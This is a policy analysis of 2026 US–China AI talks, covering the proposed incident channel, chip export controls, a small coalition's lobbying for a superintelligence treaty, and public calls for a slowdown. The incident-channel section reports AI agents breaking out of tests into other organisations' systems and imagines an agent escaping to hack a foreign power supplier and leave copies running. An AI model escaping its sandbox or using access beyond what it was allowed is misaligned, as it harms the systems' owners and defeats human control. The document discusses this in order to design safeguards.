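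It is fairly clear that the September calls for a slowdown did not start these talks, because the presidents had agreed to the talks four months earlier. Officials may simply have been alarmed by what AI could now do. In an interview before the trip, Bessent described "a step change in the power of one large language model" over the previous month, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The two trade teams had also been discussing AI before Trump left Washington.

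Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, had the best access to the Beijing summit of any private citizen, and he had a commercial interest in it. He was not on the White House's first list of business leaders for the trip, but he boarded the president's plane when it stopped in Alaska to refuel. During the visit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies. The approvals may have had nothing to do with Huang's presence, since officials could have prepared them well beforehand.

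Over the summer, people in each country attributed the talks to the other's weakness. Bessent had said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this was why the Chinese were interested. Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was getting ahead, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at its Shanghai conference in July.

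The first session took place during trade negotiations in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's report, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and names only He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer as participants. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry considered this the start of a formal AI dialogue to be led by He Lifeng and Bessent, and said the two sides would meet again before the end of November. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans also proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

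Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September and told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and guard together against misuse. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit's results included the dialogue, the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS that there was no major breakthrough but that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The Straits Times reported that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

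Washington had still published no agenda for the next session by early October, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to the Chinese state broadcaster, gave more detail in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. In it, a person involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations said that there had been very little time in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November.

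Bessent described the American aims on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue should guard against risks both countries face and prevent misunderstandings between them. He expected the two governments to compare ways of testing models and exchange practices for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he said the governments were still establishing the incident channel, more than six weeks after the presidents had agreed to it.

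The presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump's opening remarks were about trade, farmers, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz. Bessent gave the news about military AI the following day.

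The second session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report that describes several rounds of preparation, online and in person, on the agenda and the list of participants. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the session for that month. Both reports predate the planned meeting, so they don't show whether it took place. The Caixin article is also an attempt by an outsider, Gilad Abiri, to influence the agenda. Abiri argued in one of China's best-known business publications that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

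Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably take up much of their time, because they still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports and decide what happens to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The September agreement on AI set no date for anything after November.

### The two September texts

The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own list of eight agreed points the next day, but the two governments did not issue a joint statement on AI in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both documents, which match almost sentence for sentence.

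| | White House text | Chinese text in English |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
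| Direct line | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The difference over timing probably doesn't matter. Read strictly, "by November" could mean October at the latest, but Bessent was still looking forward to the session on 10 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry's phrase, "before the end of November", is consistent with both texts.

Accounts differ on when the dialogue began. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the New York conversation was the first. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the American administration expected the inaugural talks to be in November. On that view, the governments had not held any session of the new dialogue by the start of autumn.

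The disagreement over "SI" could cause more trouble. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, and Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but kept referring to artificial intelligence. The Chinese-language text quoted in World Journal's *下個月「美中AI對話」將討論什麼？* also uses the ordinary word for AI throughout.

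This politely avoided a quarrel and works well enough for a press release, but a treaty would have to define the word, because researchers use it much more narrowly than the administration does. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the system involved was not superintelligent, so there had been no "SI incident". Drafters normally prevent this with an article of definitions that is equally authentic in both languages. That work can be slow, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams spent years comparing terms without merging their definitions.

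The AI passages commit the two governments to exchange views and set up a channel, which is more than they had managed since Geneva. The passages contain no limits on development or use, no inspection provisions, and no deadline for opening the channel.

### What the presidents agreed about military AI

Bessent spoke to CNBC on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes his remarks, in which his wording changed as he spoke. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later spoke only of launching a "major military operation".

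These rules would have very different effects. The American and Chinese navies both have guns that can fire at an incoming missile without a sailor's approval, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule covering any military decision would forbid that, while one covering only major operations would almost certainly allow it and might also allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small skirmish.

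The word "involved" is also weak. A commander who has thirty seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision but may not control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions must stay with people. He added that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Brookings and Tsinghua made an early attempt to supply some with their accident games. Brookings' definition of meaningful human control, which requires an informed and conscious decision, would be a better basis for a rule than Bessent's wording.

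In Xinhua's account, Xi spoke only of keeping AI in general under human control, and VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding.

The two accounts can both be accurate. Xi may have agreed with Trump in conversation without wanting his government to publish a promise that the People's Liberation Army would have to keep. Liao told VOA that the army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an opponent does, and a rule requiring a person in every decision would slow it down. Bessent also had a reason to make the exchange sound firm, since he presented it as one of the trip's main achievements.

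The two governments probably had time to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, since Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also held a three-way meeting there that produced a declaration on peace, according to TASS. Both governments had included the 2024 Lima nuclear pledge in their own written accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons than the Lima pledge, but the evidence for it is one official's memory of a conversation. Campaigners could reasonably ask both governments to confirm it in writing. The request would be easy for the White House to meet, because Bessent has already announced the agreement on television, and Beijing's answer would show whether Xi had meant the same thing.

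### How an incident channel would work

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". He adds that it is unclear which incidents would lead either side to use it, or what they would tell each other. The comparison is a little misleading because the Moscow–Washington hotline connected governments that owned the weapons they were worried about, whereas the first people to learn of an AI accident would usually work for a company.

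Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a model that can carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. The agent escapes its test network and breaks into the computers of a Chinese electricity supplier. The American company's engineers notice six hours later. They shut down the agent on their own machines but can't tell whether it has left a copy running in China.

Parts of this have already happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, the bilingual edition of her essay on safety and mutual distrust, notes that an open-source Chinese model reportedly helped contain the Hugging Face incident. She argues from this that the two countries may need each other's help when a system fails.

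The company first has to know whether the break-in counts as an incident. Xiao's wide list of events for such a channel includes serious safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, large cyber events involving AI, failures affecting critical infrastructure, and newly discovered vulnerabilities. The electricity case would fall under several of these. The American proposal in September was for incidents that count as national security threats, and a company lawyer could argue that an agent which read some files and switched nothing off was not such a threat.

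A low reporting threshold would produce so many reports that officials would stop reading them carefully, while a high one would let each government decide that its own accident was too small to report. To avoid both problems, the rule could rely on observable facts. It could require a warning whenever an AI agent enters a computer system in the other country without permission and its developer cannot confirm within a few hours that the agent has stopped. The governments would then not have to agree on what counts as a national security threat before issuing a warning.

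The engineers also need someone to call. Xiao describes a gap in both countries between the companies and universities that understand frontier models and the governments that have the power to act. Her proposed emergency contact points would help, but the choice of agencies is awkward because the Treasury and China's trade negotiators lead the dialogue, and neither defends power stations against hackers. A workable arrangement would need duty officers who are available at all hours, can reach the laboratories in their own country, and are allowed to send a warning without waiting for a minister's approval.

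When the message reaches Beijing, the Chinese duty officer has to check that it is real. Authentication matters more now than in the 1960s because AI can imitate an official's voice and face. The two governments would need to exchange cryptographic keys (secret codes that prove who sent a message) in advance and regularly send test messages to check that the system works. Written messages are easier to authenticate and translate than calls.

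Even an authentic message can be false. The officer might suspect that American intelligence had broken into the grid deliberately and was now calling it an accident. To reduce that suspicion, the warning should contain details that Chinese engineers can check, such as the addresses the agent came from, the times it was active and the weakness it used to get in. However, China would also learn from these details what an American agent can do and which weakness it found. Spies would never report their own operations through the channel, and an agent built on a freely downloadable Chinese model might belong to a criminal in a third country whom neither government knows about.

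The hardest problem is giving a government a reason to report its own failure. Suppose American officials see a 20% chance that China will discover the intrusion unaided and take it for an attack. If they also think Beijing would believe a warning, they gain by sending one only when the expected damage from being misunderstood is more than five times the harm of admitting the accident. At a 5% chance, the damage would have to be more than twenty times the harm. Officials who believe nobody will notice are therefore strongly tempted to keep quiet.

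The two governments could make it less risky for companies to admit problems by agreeing that reports stay confidential and are not grounds for punishment. This is particularly important for Chinese companies. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI firms in the summer, and his department, the Treasury, administers American sanctions, so a Chinese laboratory would hesitate to file a report that in effect went to the Treasury.

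Yuyuan Tantian's account of the November agenda shows that somebody on the Chinese side has considered these problems. It lists which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen when a country does not report. A penalty for not reporting would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy, which is much closer to what treaty advocates want. However, a state-media account is not an official proposal, and in February 2023 the Chinese government declined a crisis call from the American defence secretary after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

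The channel might be most useful when the victim's government calls first, since it has every reason to do so. The first useful message may be a question from Beijing about whether the intruder at the Chinese electricity company is American. Washington could then answer without having to volunteer anything. Small exchanges like this would give both sides a record against which to judge a more serious warning later.

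### Chips as the main obstacle

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the 2024 Geneva talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship. Beijing also objected to export controls there, and that objection remains. Training frontier models takes thousands of advanced chips, and Chinese companies want either to buy better ones or to stop depending on the United States for them.

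Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the company's most advanced chip that Chinese companies may buy with a licence. A January 2026 rule requires that the US government receive part of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing. In May, each approved Chinese buyer could order up to 75,000 chips, or 750,000 for ten buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered any when Fudan University published its analysis later that month.

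Trump said China had not approved purchases "because they chose not to", preferring to develop its own chips. Fudan's analysts blamed the conditions attached to the sales. Testing on American soil raised fears in China that somebody might tamper with the chips or build in a backdoor, and paying a share of the revenue would have meant accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. Both explanations are probably partly true. Chinese-made chips already had more than 41% of the home market for AI accelerators in 2025, so Beijing had less need of American ones. After Shenzhen, Bessent confirmed that the H200 was still the most advanced chip the US would sell to China and said the Chinese had placed few orders. He thought China's own chips were probably many years behind.

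Chinese developers can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power in data centres abroad and training their models there remotely. The Commerce Department moved against this on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, and tightened China's access to advanced chips more generally. The measures followed a scandal over allegations that a woman who had a relationship with Huang was connected to Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned, and China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations groundless. Bessent had wanted a rule on remote access for months, so the scandal may have affected the timing more than the policy.

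Washington has several reasons for the controls. In May Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States. In a memorandum before the Beijing summit, the White House accused foreign actors, mostly in China, of large-scale "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. The American lead in models is not large. Fudan's analysts cite Stanford University's finding that the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking in March 2026. Officials may conclude from that figure that chips are among the few advantages the United States has left.

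Bessent and Xiao disagree about how the controls affect diplomacy. Bessent believes Beijing is interested in guardrails because of the American lead, which the controls help to preserve. Xiao argued that new restrictions just before a session would damage the minimum of trust that officials need. Bessent's view gained some support in November, when Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after the tightening and welcomed Trump warmly. But the meeting does not show that Chinese negotiators would offer anything substantial in return. Beijing can continue a dialogue because it values calm and still refuse to discuss the matters Washington cares about most.

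Trading chips for limits on AI would be hard to arrange, because China could abandon a promise to limit training a year after the United States had shipped chips it could not recall. Selling in instalments would help, because Washington could stop the next delivery if China broke its promise. Fudan's analysts also expect the two countries to deal with chips in phases. But Chinese companies are not using the quotas they already have, so more H200s would be a poor inducement. Washington would have to offer better chips or the machines that make them, which Rubio and many members of Congress want to withhold.

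The controls could also make a later treaty harder to verify. American officials know a good deal about chips that American companies design and sell, but much less about chips that China designs and makes itself. According to Asia Times, the prevailing Chinese view is that more restrictions will only speed up self-sufficiency. If so, each new restriction reduces the share of Chinese computing power that outsiders can count from sales records. A treaty might also call for monitoring devices on chips, and Chinese officials, who already fear tampering, would be suspicious of those too.

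### What Trump and Xi are each offering

Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI. In Shenzhen he called it something "we have to watch". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had drawn a similar distinction in September, when he supported dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". The administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

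These statements leave room for the narrow agreements that Bessent is pursuing on accidents, testing methods, human command and keeping dangerous models from criminals. Such agreements would still leave the United States free to train whatever it likes. Washington does not oppose every kind of worldwide rule. In May Bessent spoke of putting American best practices and values into AI models and then rolling them out "to the world". The administration seems to object to rules that other governments write or that an international body could enforce against American companies.

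Xi's language is friendlier to international cooperation. Guo said after the Washington summit that the dialogue with the United States was an important part of global AI governance and that the United Nations should have a central role. China has also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. These proposals appeal to countries that have no frontier laboratories and want a say in AI governance. They would also give China a forum where it has many partners and the United States would struggle to get its way.

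Xi has been much less specific about what China would give up. Xiao wrote at the end of August that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda or objectives for the talks. In his reported remarks to Trump in September and November, Xi spoke about misuse, safety risks and human control, but did not offer to slow Chinese development or let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories. Campaigners who take "coordination" as support for a ceiling on frontier AI are adding something that is not in those remarks.

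The plan to compare testing methods may be the most useful part of the official agenda for people who want a treaty. Governments cannot enforce a limit on dangerous abilities until they agree on how to measure them, and the Chinese authorities already have experience examining models before release. Abiri's proposal in Caixin would extend the talks from comparing tests to discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Officials could discuss this in the US–China dialogue without going against Trump's opposition to global governance. The G20 is a less promising forum because the host government of the Miami summit has already asked members to leave AI alone.

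## A small coalition's campaign to reach Trump through his advisers

The official talks have not produced any limit on frontier AI. Rufo Guerreschi, a former technology entrepreneur who works from Rome and Zurich, is trying to change that by persuading the people Trump listens to. His Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants Trump and Xi to lead a binding global treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it calls this the "Deal of the Century". The coalition has published its targets, its methods and many of its costs, which few lobbying campaigns do. But almost all the figures on its size and results come from the coalition itself, and nobody outside it appears to have checked them.

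### From a world assembly to Trump's inner circle

In July 2024, Guerreschi's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* began an effort to unite non-governmental organisations, and later states, behind a new global body for AI. The coalition is named after the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. The Trustless Computing Association, a digital-security group Guerreschi had founded ten years earlier, convened the coalition, which launched publicly that December.

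By early 2026 Guerreschi counted ten member organisations and more than 40 advisers. The members include the AI working group of the World Federalist Movement and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development. PauseAI's *CBPAI* confirms that the group joined. The advisers include a former chief cryptologist of the National Security Agency (NSA) and an emeritus professor of international law at Princeton. Guerreschi sometimes describes the advisers as "from the NSA" and other institutions, which could wrongly suggest that those institutions support the campaign.

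Guerreschi at first did not want to leave the treaty to the US and China. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025), he argued that nobody could judge the progress of a US–China negotiation until the text came out, and that other countries would reject strict bans they had not helped to write. He proposed a constituent assembly of states instead, modelled on the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787.

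Around the end of 2025 the coalition reported "a major strategic pivot from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion". It now argues that safety research and other AI governance work will not matter unless the United States and China agree to a treaty before superintelligence arrives. Because Xi has called for global AI governance since 2023, the coalition considers Trump the bottleneck, and it is trying to win over the dozen or so people it thinks could persuade him.

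The coalition reports $70,000 in funding to date. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $60,000 in February 2025, and Ryan Kidd, a grantmaker on the funding site Manifund, gave $10,000 that October. Around June 2026 Guerreschi announced another $45,000 from Tallinn's fund, which the $70,000 total appears not to include. The coalition says it spends about $7,500 a month, so $70,000 would last just over nine months. Guerreschi has described "recurrent and extended funding gaps". He is the only full-time employee, and the coalition also has a part-time chief operating officer but no office.

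Volunteers have given about 2,000 hours, roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. An early breakdown listed 750 hours for Guerreschi and 130 for Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder. In mid-2026 Guerreschi wrote that fundraising and administration were taking up far too much of his time, and that he was considering letting another organisation take over the team.

### How the campaign works

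The coalition begins by choosing its targets. Its lists from early 2026 include Vice President JD Vance; Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence; the investors Peter Thiel and David Sacks; the campaigner and podcaster Steve Bannon; the broadcasters Joe Rogan and Tucker Carlson; and Pope Leo XIV. They also include the heads of several AI companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The lists have ranged from ten "primary targets" to more than fourteen profiles, and the coalition now speaks of twelve "power brokers".

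It then studies what each person has said and written. Its Strategic Memo, 356 pages long in the December 2025 version, profiles each target's interests, philosophy and predictions about AI, and sets out a strategy for persuading that person. Guerreschi says the profiles draw on more than 517 articles and videos, while the coalition cites more than 667 sources in one of its updates. He concludes that most of the targets share religious or other non-secular humanist values and are privately uneasy about an unrestrained race to superintelligence. Public interviews can show what values someone professes, but they are much weaker evidence of what that person thinks in private.

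The coalition uses each profile to write a letter that makes the case in the target's own terms. It publishes these letters and tries to get them delivered by hand. It believes a warm introduction works much better than a cold approach, so it looks for "introducers", meaning friends, colleagues or staff who can bring a letter to the target's attention. The plan for early 2026 was to get private commitments from three or four targets, who would then go to Trump together before his first summit with Xi. In September the coalition added a round table in Washington, which it has since turned into private consultations on what a treaty should contain.

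The coalition bases its pitch to Trump on a profile of him. It sees him as a dealmaker who wants a place in history, so it presents the treaty as his signature achievement and says it would be worth "100 Nobel Peace Prizes". Because he distrusts anything that looks like weakness, it calls the treaty "peace through strength" and says it would secure American economic leadership and prevent Chinese dominance. It also appeals to his fear for his own life and his family's. Finally, it appeals to destiny, because the United States presented the Baruch Plan on 14 June 1946, the day Trump was born, and within an hour of his birth according to the coalition. In its pitch, Trump would finish what President Truman started and retire in 2029 "widely cherished the world over".

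Guerreschi also argues that Trump has a political motive to pursue a treaty. Trump's approval rating was between 35 and 40% when Guerreschi wrote, and Guerreschi cited a finding that 77% of American voters support a strong international AI treaty. Low ratings do suggest that Trump needs a success, but he could get one more quickly from a tariff deal or a large sale of soybeans, both of which he has pursued with Xi. Voters who support a treaty in a poll may also not care enough about it to change how they vote.

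Other people have made much the same pitch in public. In April 2025, Brundage and Werner (2025) told Trump in *America First Meets Safety First* that an "AI deal" with China could define his legacy. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) appealed to his hopes of a Nobel Peace Prize that July, and Altman has since used a Nobel argument too. Before the September 2026 summit, the Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* urged Trump to use his dealmaking to get a strong agreement. Guerreschi says almost nobody else does the "operational" work of building a political coalition for a treaty. That may be true, but the argument was already widely available, so Trump repeating it would not show that he got it from the coalition.

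### The treaty, and the fear of a world autocracy

The treaty would create a permanent international organisation. *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, an earlier funding request by Guerreschi that raised nothing, described three bodies. An AI Safety Agency would set and enforce worldwide standards, a Global Public Benefit AI Lab would develop safe systems with several hundred billion dollars, and an IT Security Agency would supply the secure technology the other two depend on.

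Such an organisation's inspectors would need the power to find every large cluster of advanced chips, learn what each was used for, and shut down projects that governments or rich companies wanted to continue. Whoever controlled the inspectors could use the same powers to spy on rivals or hold them back, and the organisation's own laboratory might end up with the strongest AI in the world. Guerreschi takes this danger seriously, writing that many people "understandably" would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that ends in an authoritarian dystopia.

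His answer relies heavily on who writes the rules. *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, an essay on his website, proposes an assembly in which no state has a veto. *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, another essay there, proposes a charter that becomes binding once 65% of the participating states ratify it, and says the United States and China might get moderately more say than the others. The coalition's predecessor, the *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, aimed for a federal, democratic system. In a federation the central body has only the powers its members give it, so governments would keep control of everything else. The Strategic Memo also has 13 pages on enforcement meant to prevent both superintelligence and authoritarianism, and Guerreschi claims the treaty is "likely or highly likely" to prevent both.

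Involving many states would make it harder for one country to take over the organisation. Preventing a majority from abusing its powers would also require narrow legal limits, independent courts and some way for members to leave. Guerreschi's change of strategy has also weakened this answer. He first wanted many countries to write the treaty because he did not trust Washington and Beijing to do it alone, but he now wants those two to lead. They would probably insist on vetoes, as the great powers did at the United Nations, and the organisation could then do little against either. It is hard to see why either would join without vetoes, least of all under Trump.

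Peter Thiel would be a hard test of the coalition's answer. Fortune's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026) reported on his theory of the Antichrist, which he has linked to the regulation of technology. *EA as Antichrist*, an essay about his thought, quotes an interviewer summarizing his view that people worry about nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI but not enough about a one-world government. The coalition could write to Thiel in his own terms, arguing that an uncontrolled race is more likely to lead to such a government because the winner could dominate everyone else. He could reply that a race has several competitors, whereas the treaty would create a central authority from the start.

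### Is Trump really the bottleneck?

Xi speaks more warmly about international AI governance than Trump, and *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* found some hope among Chinese specialists that the official talks could go further. But the coalition's treaty would require limits and foreign inspection, and Xi has publicly offered neither.

The AI organisation that Xi launched in July also fits badly with that treaty. According to The Jerusalem Post, he used it to promote China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a challenge to American influence. Once a developer releases such a model, no inspector can recall the copies. A treaty that stopped superintelligence would probably have to restrict the release of the most capable models, so China would give up one of its main ways of winning partners. Washington was alarmed when Kazakhstan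 joined both Xi's organisation and a rival American-led group. While the two governments are competing for members, they may not be ready to found a single world body.

Even Americans who want to work with China on AI often want much less than the coalition does. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, now runs the AI Policy Network and probably has better access to the administration than Guerreschi does. On the eve of the Beijing summit, Beall (2026) urged Trump to seek a framework on the weaponisation of AI and "runaway risk", to compete without restraint on everything else, and to refuse the broader concession Xi was hoping for. In July, Brookings published an argument that the talks should stay a modest exchange of technical practices and not become an arms-control negotiation. The Center for American Progress wanted officials to discuss loss of control in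 September but warned against expecting a treaty from the session.

Persuading Trump might be necessary, but it would not be enough. Xi would also have to accept inspection, experts would have to show that inspection works, and two thirds of the Senate might have to approve the treaty. The coalition could fairly reply that little of this will happen unless a president asks for it.

### Would a few advisers be enough?

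The coalition's plan also assumes that Trump will change his mind if the right people press him together. Bannon, one of its targets, has already tried alone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in December 2025 that he had been attacking the administration's AI policy in private as well as in public, while Trump kept accelerating AI development. Bannon could already reach Trump without an introduction, and he has considerable influence with Trump's supporters. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* describes how closely Trump has tied his legacy to the technology, so he would have a lot to lose by changing course.

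This counts against the plan but doesn't refute it, because the coalition wants three or four advisers to act together. Bessent's success with his chip rule suggests that allies can help, but that was a single measure that the Commerce Department could issue by itself. The coalition needs Altman, who sells AI, and Bannon, who fears what it will do to American workers, to agree on a world organisation. Even if both told a visitor that they worry about superintelligence, they might disagree about everything a treaty would have to include.

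The choice of targets is also open to question. The coalition's lists from early 2026 end in "and others", but they do not name Bessent, Greer, Wiles or Miller. Sacks and Gabbard have left the posts they held when the coalition profiled them. A long psychological profile takes months to write and can lose much of its value when its subject leaves a post. A treaty proposal written for whoever holds the office would stay useful longer, though it might interest each officeholder less.

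### Whom the coalition has reached

The October 2025 "persuasion tour" of California and Washington is the best-documented part of the campaign. The coalition says it made more than 85 contacts, having expected 15 to 20, and spent about $180 per "high-value" meeting. The contacts included 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of them senior advisers to two of the coalition's targets, and 18 engagements with people in national security. Together these make up fewer than half of the total. The coalition also left letters with staff at the three companies' headquarters and found people who could introduce it to two of its ten main targets.

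If these figures are accurate, a group with very little money secured a surprising number of meetings. However, the figures measure access to staff, and a policy officer at an AI company may accept a meeting simply to learn what campaigners are planning. The coalition set more demanding goals for 2026, and its later updates allow a partial comparison of its results with those goals.

| Goal for 2026 | Reported by the coalition since |
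|---|---|
| 5–8 substantive meetings with targets themselves | None reported |
| 30 or more contacts with targets or their senior staff | "Working channels" to four of twelve targets |
| A second tour, of Washington, the Mar-a-Lago area and Rome | No tour reported; one round table in Washington in September |
| Version 3.0 of the Strategic Memo by February | Version 2.9 in August; 3.0 still in draft |

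In its latest appeal for money, the coalition does not name the four targets or explain what it means by a "working" channel, which could be anything from a trusted friend who passes on messages to an assistant who answers email. The coalition had hoped that officials from the State Department, the Commerce Department or the White House science office would attend the September round table, but it has not reported that any did. It also drafted a programme for a June meeting in Rome that would open with the Vatican's role in a treaty, but its later updates don't mention the meeting.

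The only known accounts of these contacts come from the coalition itself. Kidd has not published an assessment of his grant, although Guerreschi has asked him for one. There is no public evidence that the campaign changed any target's position or that the Strategic Memo reached Trump. The coalition sent out an open letter to him on 12 May, the day before his visit to Beijing began. The letter can't explain the agreement to hold talks, because American and Chinese trade officials were already discussing AI by then.

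In a 2025 appeal, the coalition gave itself a 5–15% chance of influencing Trump, and gave Trump a 10–30% chance of success if it did. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.5–4.5%, which the coalition narrowed to 1–3%. It did not base either range on the record of earlier campaigns. It argued that even a 0.1% chance would justify the cost, since the treaty could prevent human extinction. That reasoning would justify almost any campaign with the same aim, so it doesn't help a donor choose between this one and, say, Beall's. It also leaves out the possibility that a clumsy letter about a world treaty would make an adviser less willing to read a better one.

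Outsiders who reached a president's circle usually already knew someone in it. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who argued against biological weapons during Nixon's presidency, already knew Henry Kissinger. Guerreschi cites his social connections in Palm Beach and his long acquaintance with a senior figure in a Vatican AI organisation. These might lead to an introduction, but there is no public sign yet that they have led to a conversation with Trump.

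### The ethics of tailored persuasion

Lobbyists have always adapted their arguments to the listener, and a campaigner who talks to Bannon about jobs and to the Pope about human dignity isn't necessarily deceiving either of them. The practice is harder to defend when the arguments conflict. *The ASI Race*, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI's draft programme for Rome, includes the question of whether a US–China deal could "contain China" and strengthen Western and Catholic values. In January 2025, Guerreschi had promised that the same kind of treaty would greatly advance China's well-being and social harmony. A treaty might conceivably do both, but a Chinese official who read the Rome programme would have good reason to doubt the coalition's good faith.

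Guerreschi has answered part of this objection. In an online exchange with critics, he accepted that advisers might win Trump over for the wrong reasons, such as vanity. He evidently thinks the result matters more than the motive. But the motive could affect the result. A president who signs a treaty to win a prize has little reason to defend it once he has the prize and inspectors start to annoy American companies.

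The coalition would probably explain the conflict between versions by saying that each letter stresses a different real benefit of one treaty, and that it publishes the letters so anyone can compare them. Publication is a good defence against the charge of secret manipulation, but Trump's friends would still approach him privately, and voters could not hear what they had promised him. The coalition would probably answer that companies opposed to regulation also lobby him privately, and that Congress would examine any treaty before it took effect. The point about Congress is reasonable for a treaty that goes to the Senate, but weaker for a political commitment, which need not go there.

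The coalition has also said that, with two or three more employees, it could use AI tools to turn the Strategic Memo into mass personalised outreach, with 10 to 50 times its present impact. That would make conflicting promises more likely, because nobody would be reading every letter closely. Advisers who found out that AI had written their letters might also stop trusting the friends who passed them on.

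## Public appeals for an AI slowdown before the September 2026 summit

While Guerreschi's coalition was writing to advisers one at a time in the hope of a private hearing, much better-known people were making their case in public. Between October 2025 and September 2026, AI researchers, unions, religious groups, a senator and the heads of leading AI companies all called for some kind of restraint on AI. Some asked for a ban on superintelligence and others for slower development. More than a thousand employees of AI companies asked only for the tools that would make a slowdown possible.

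### From a ban to a speed limit

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The demand is one sentence long and names no government, treaty or means of enforcement, which probably made it easier for people who disagree on most other issues to sign.

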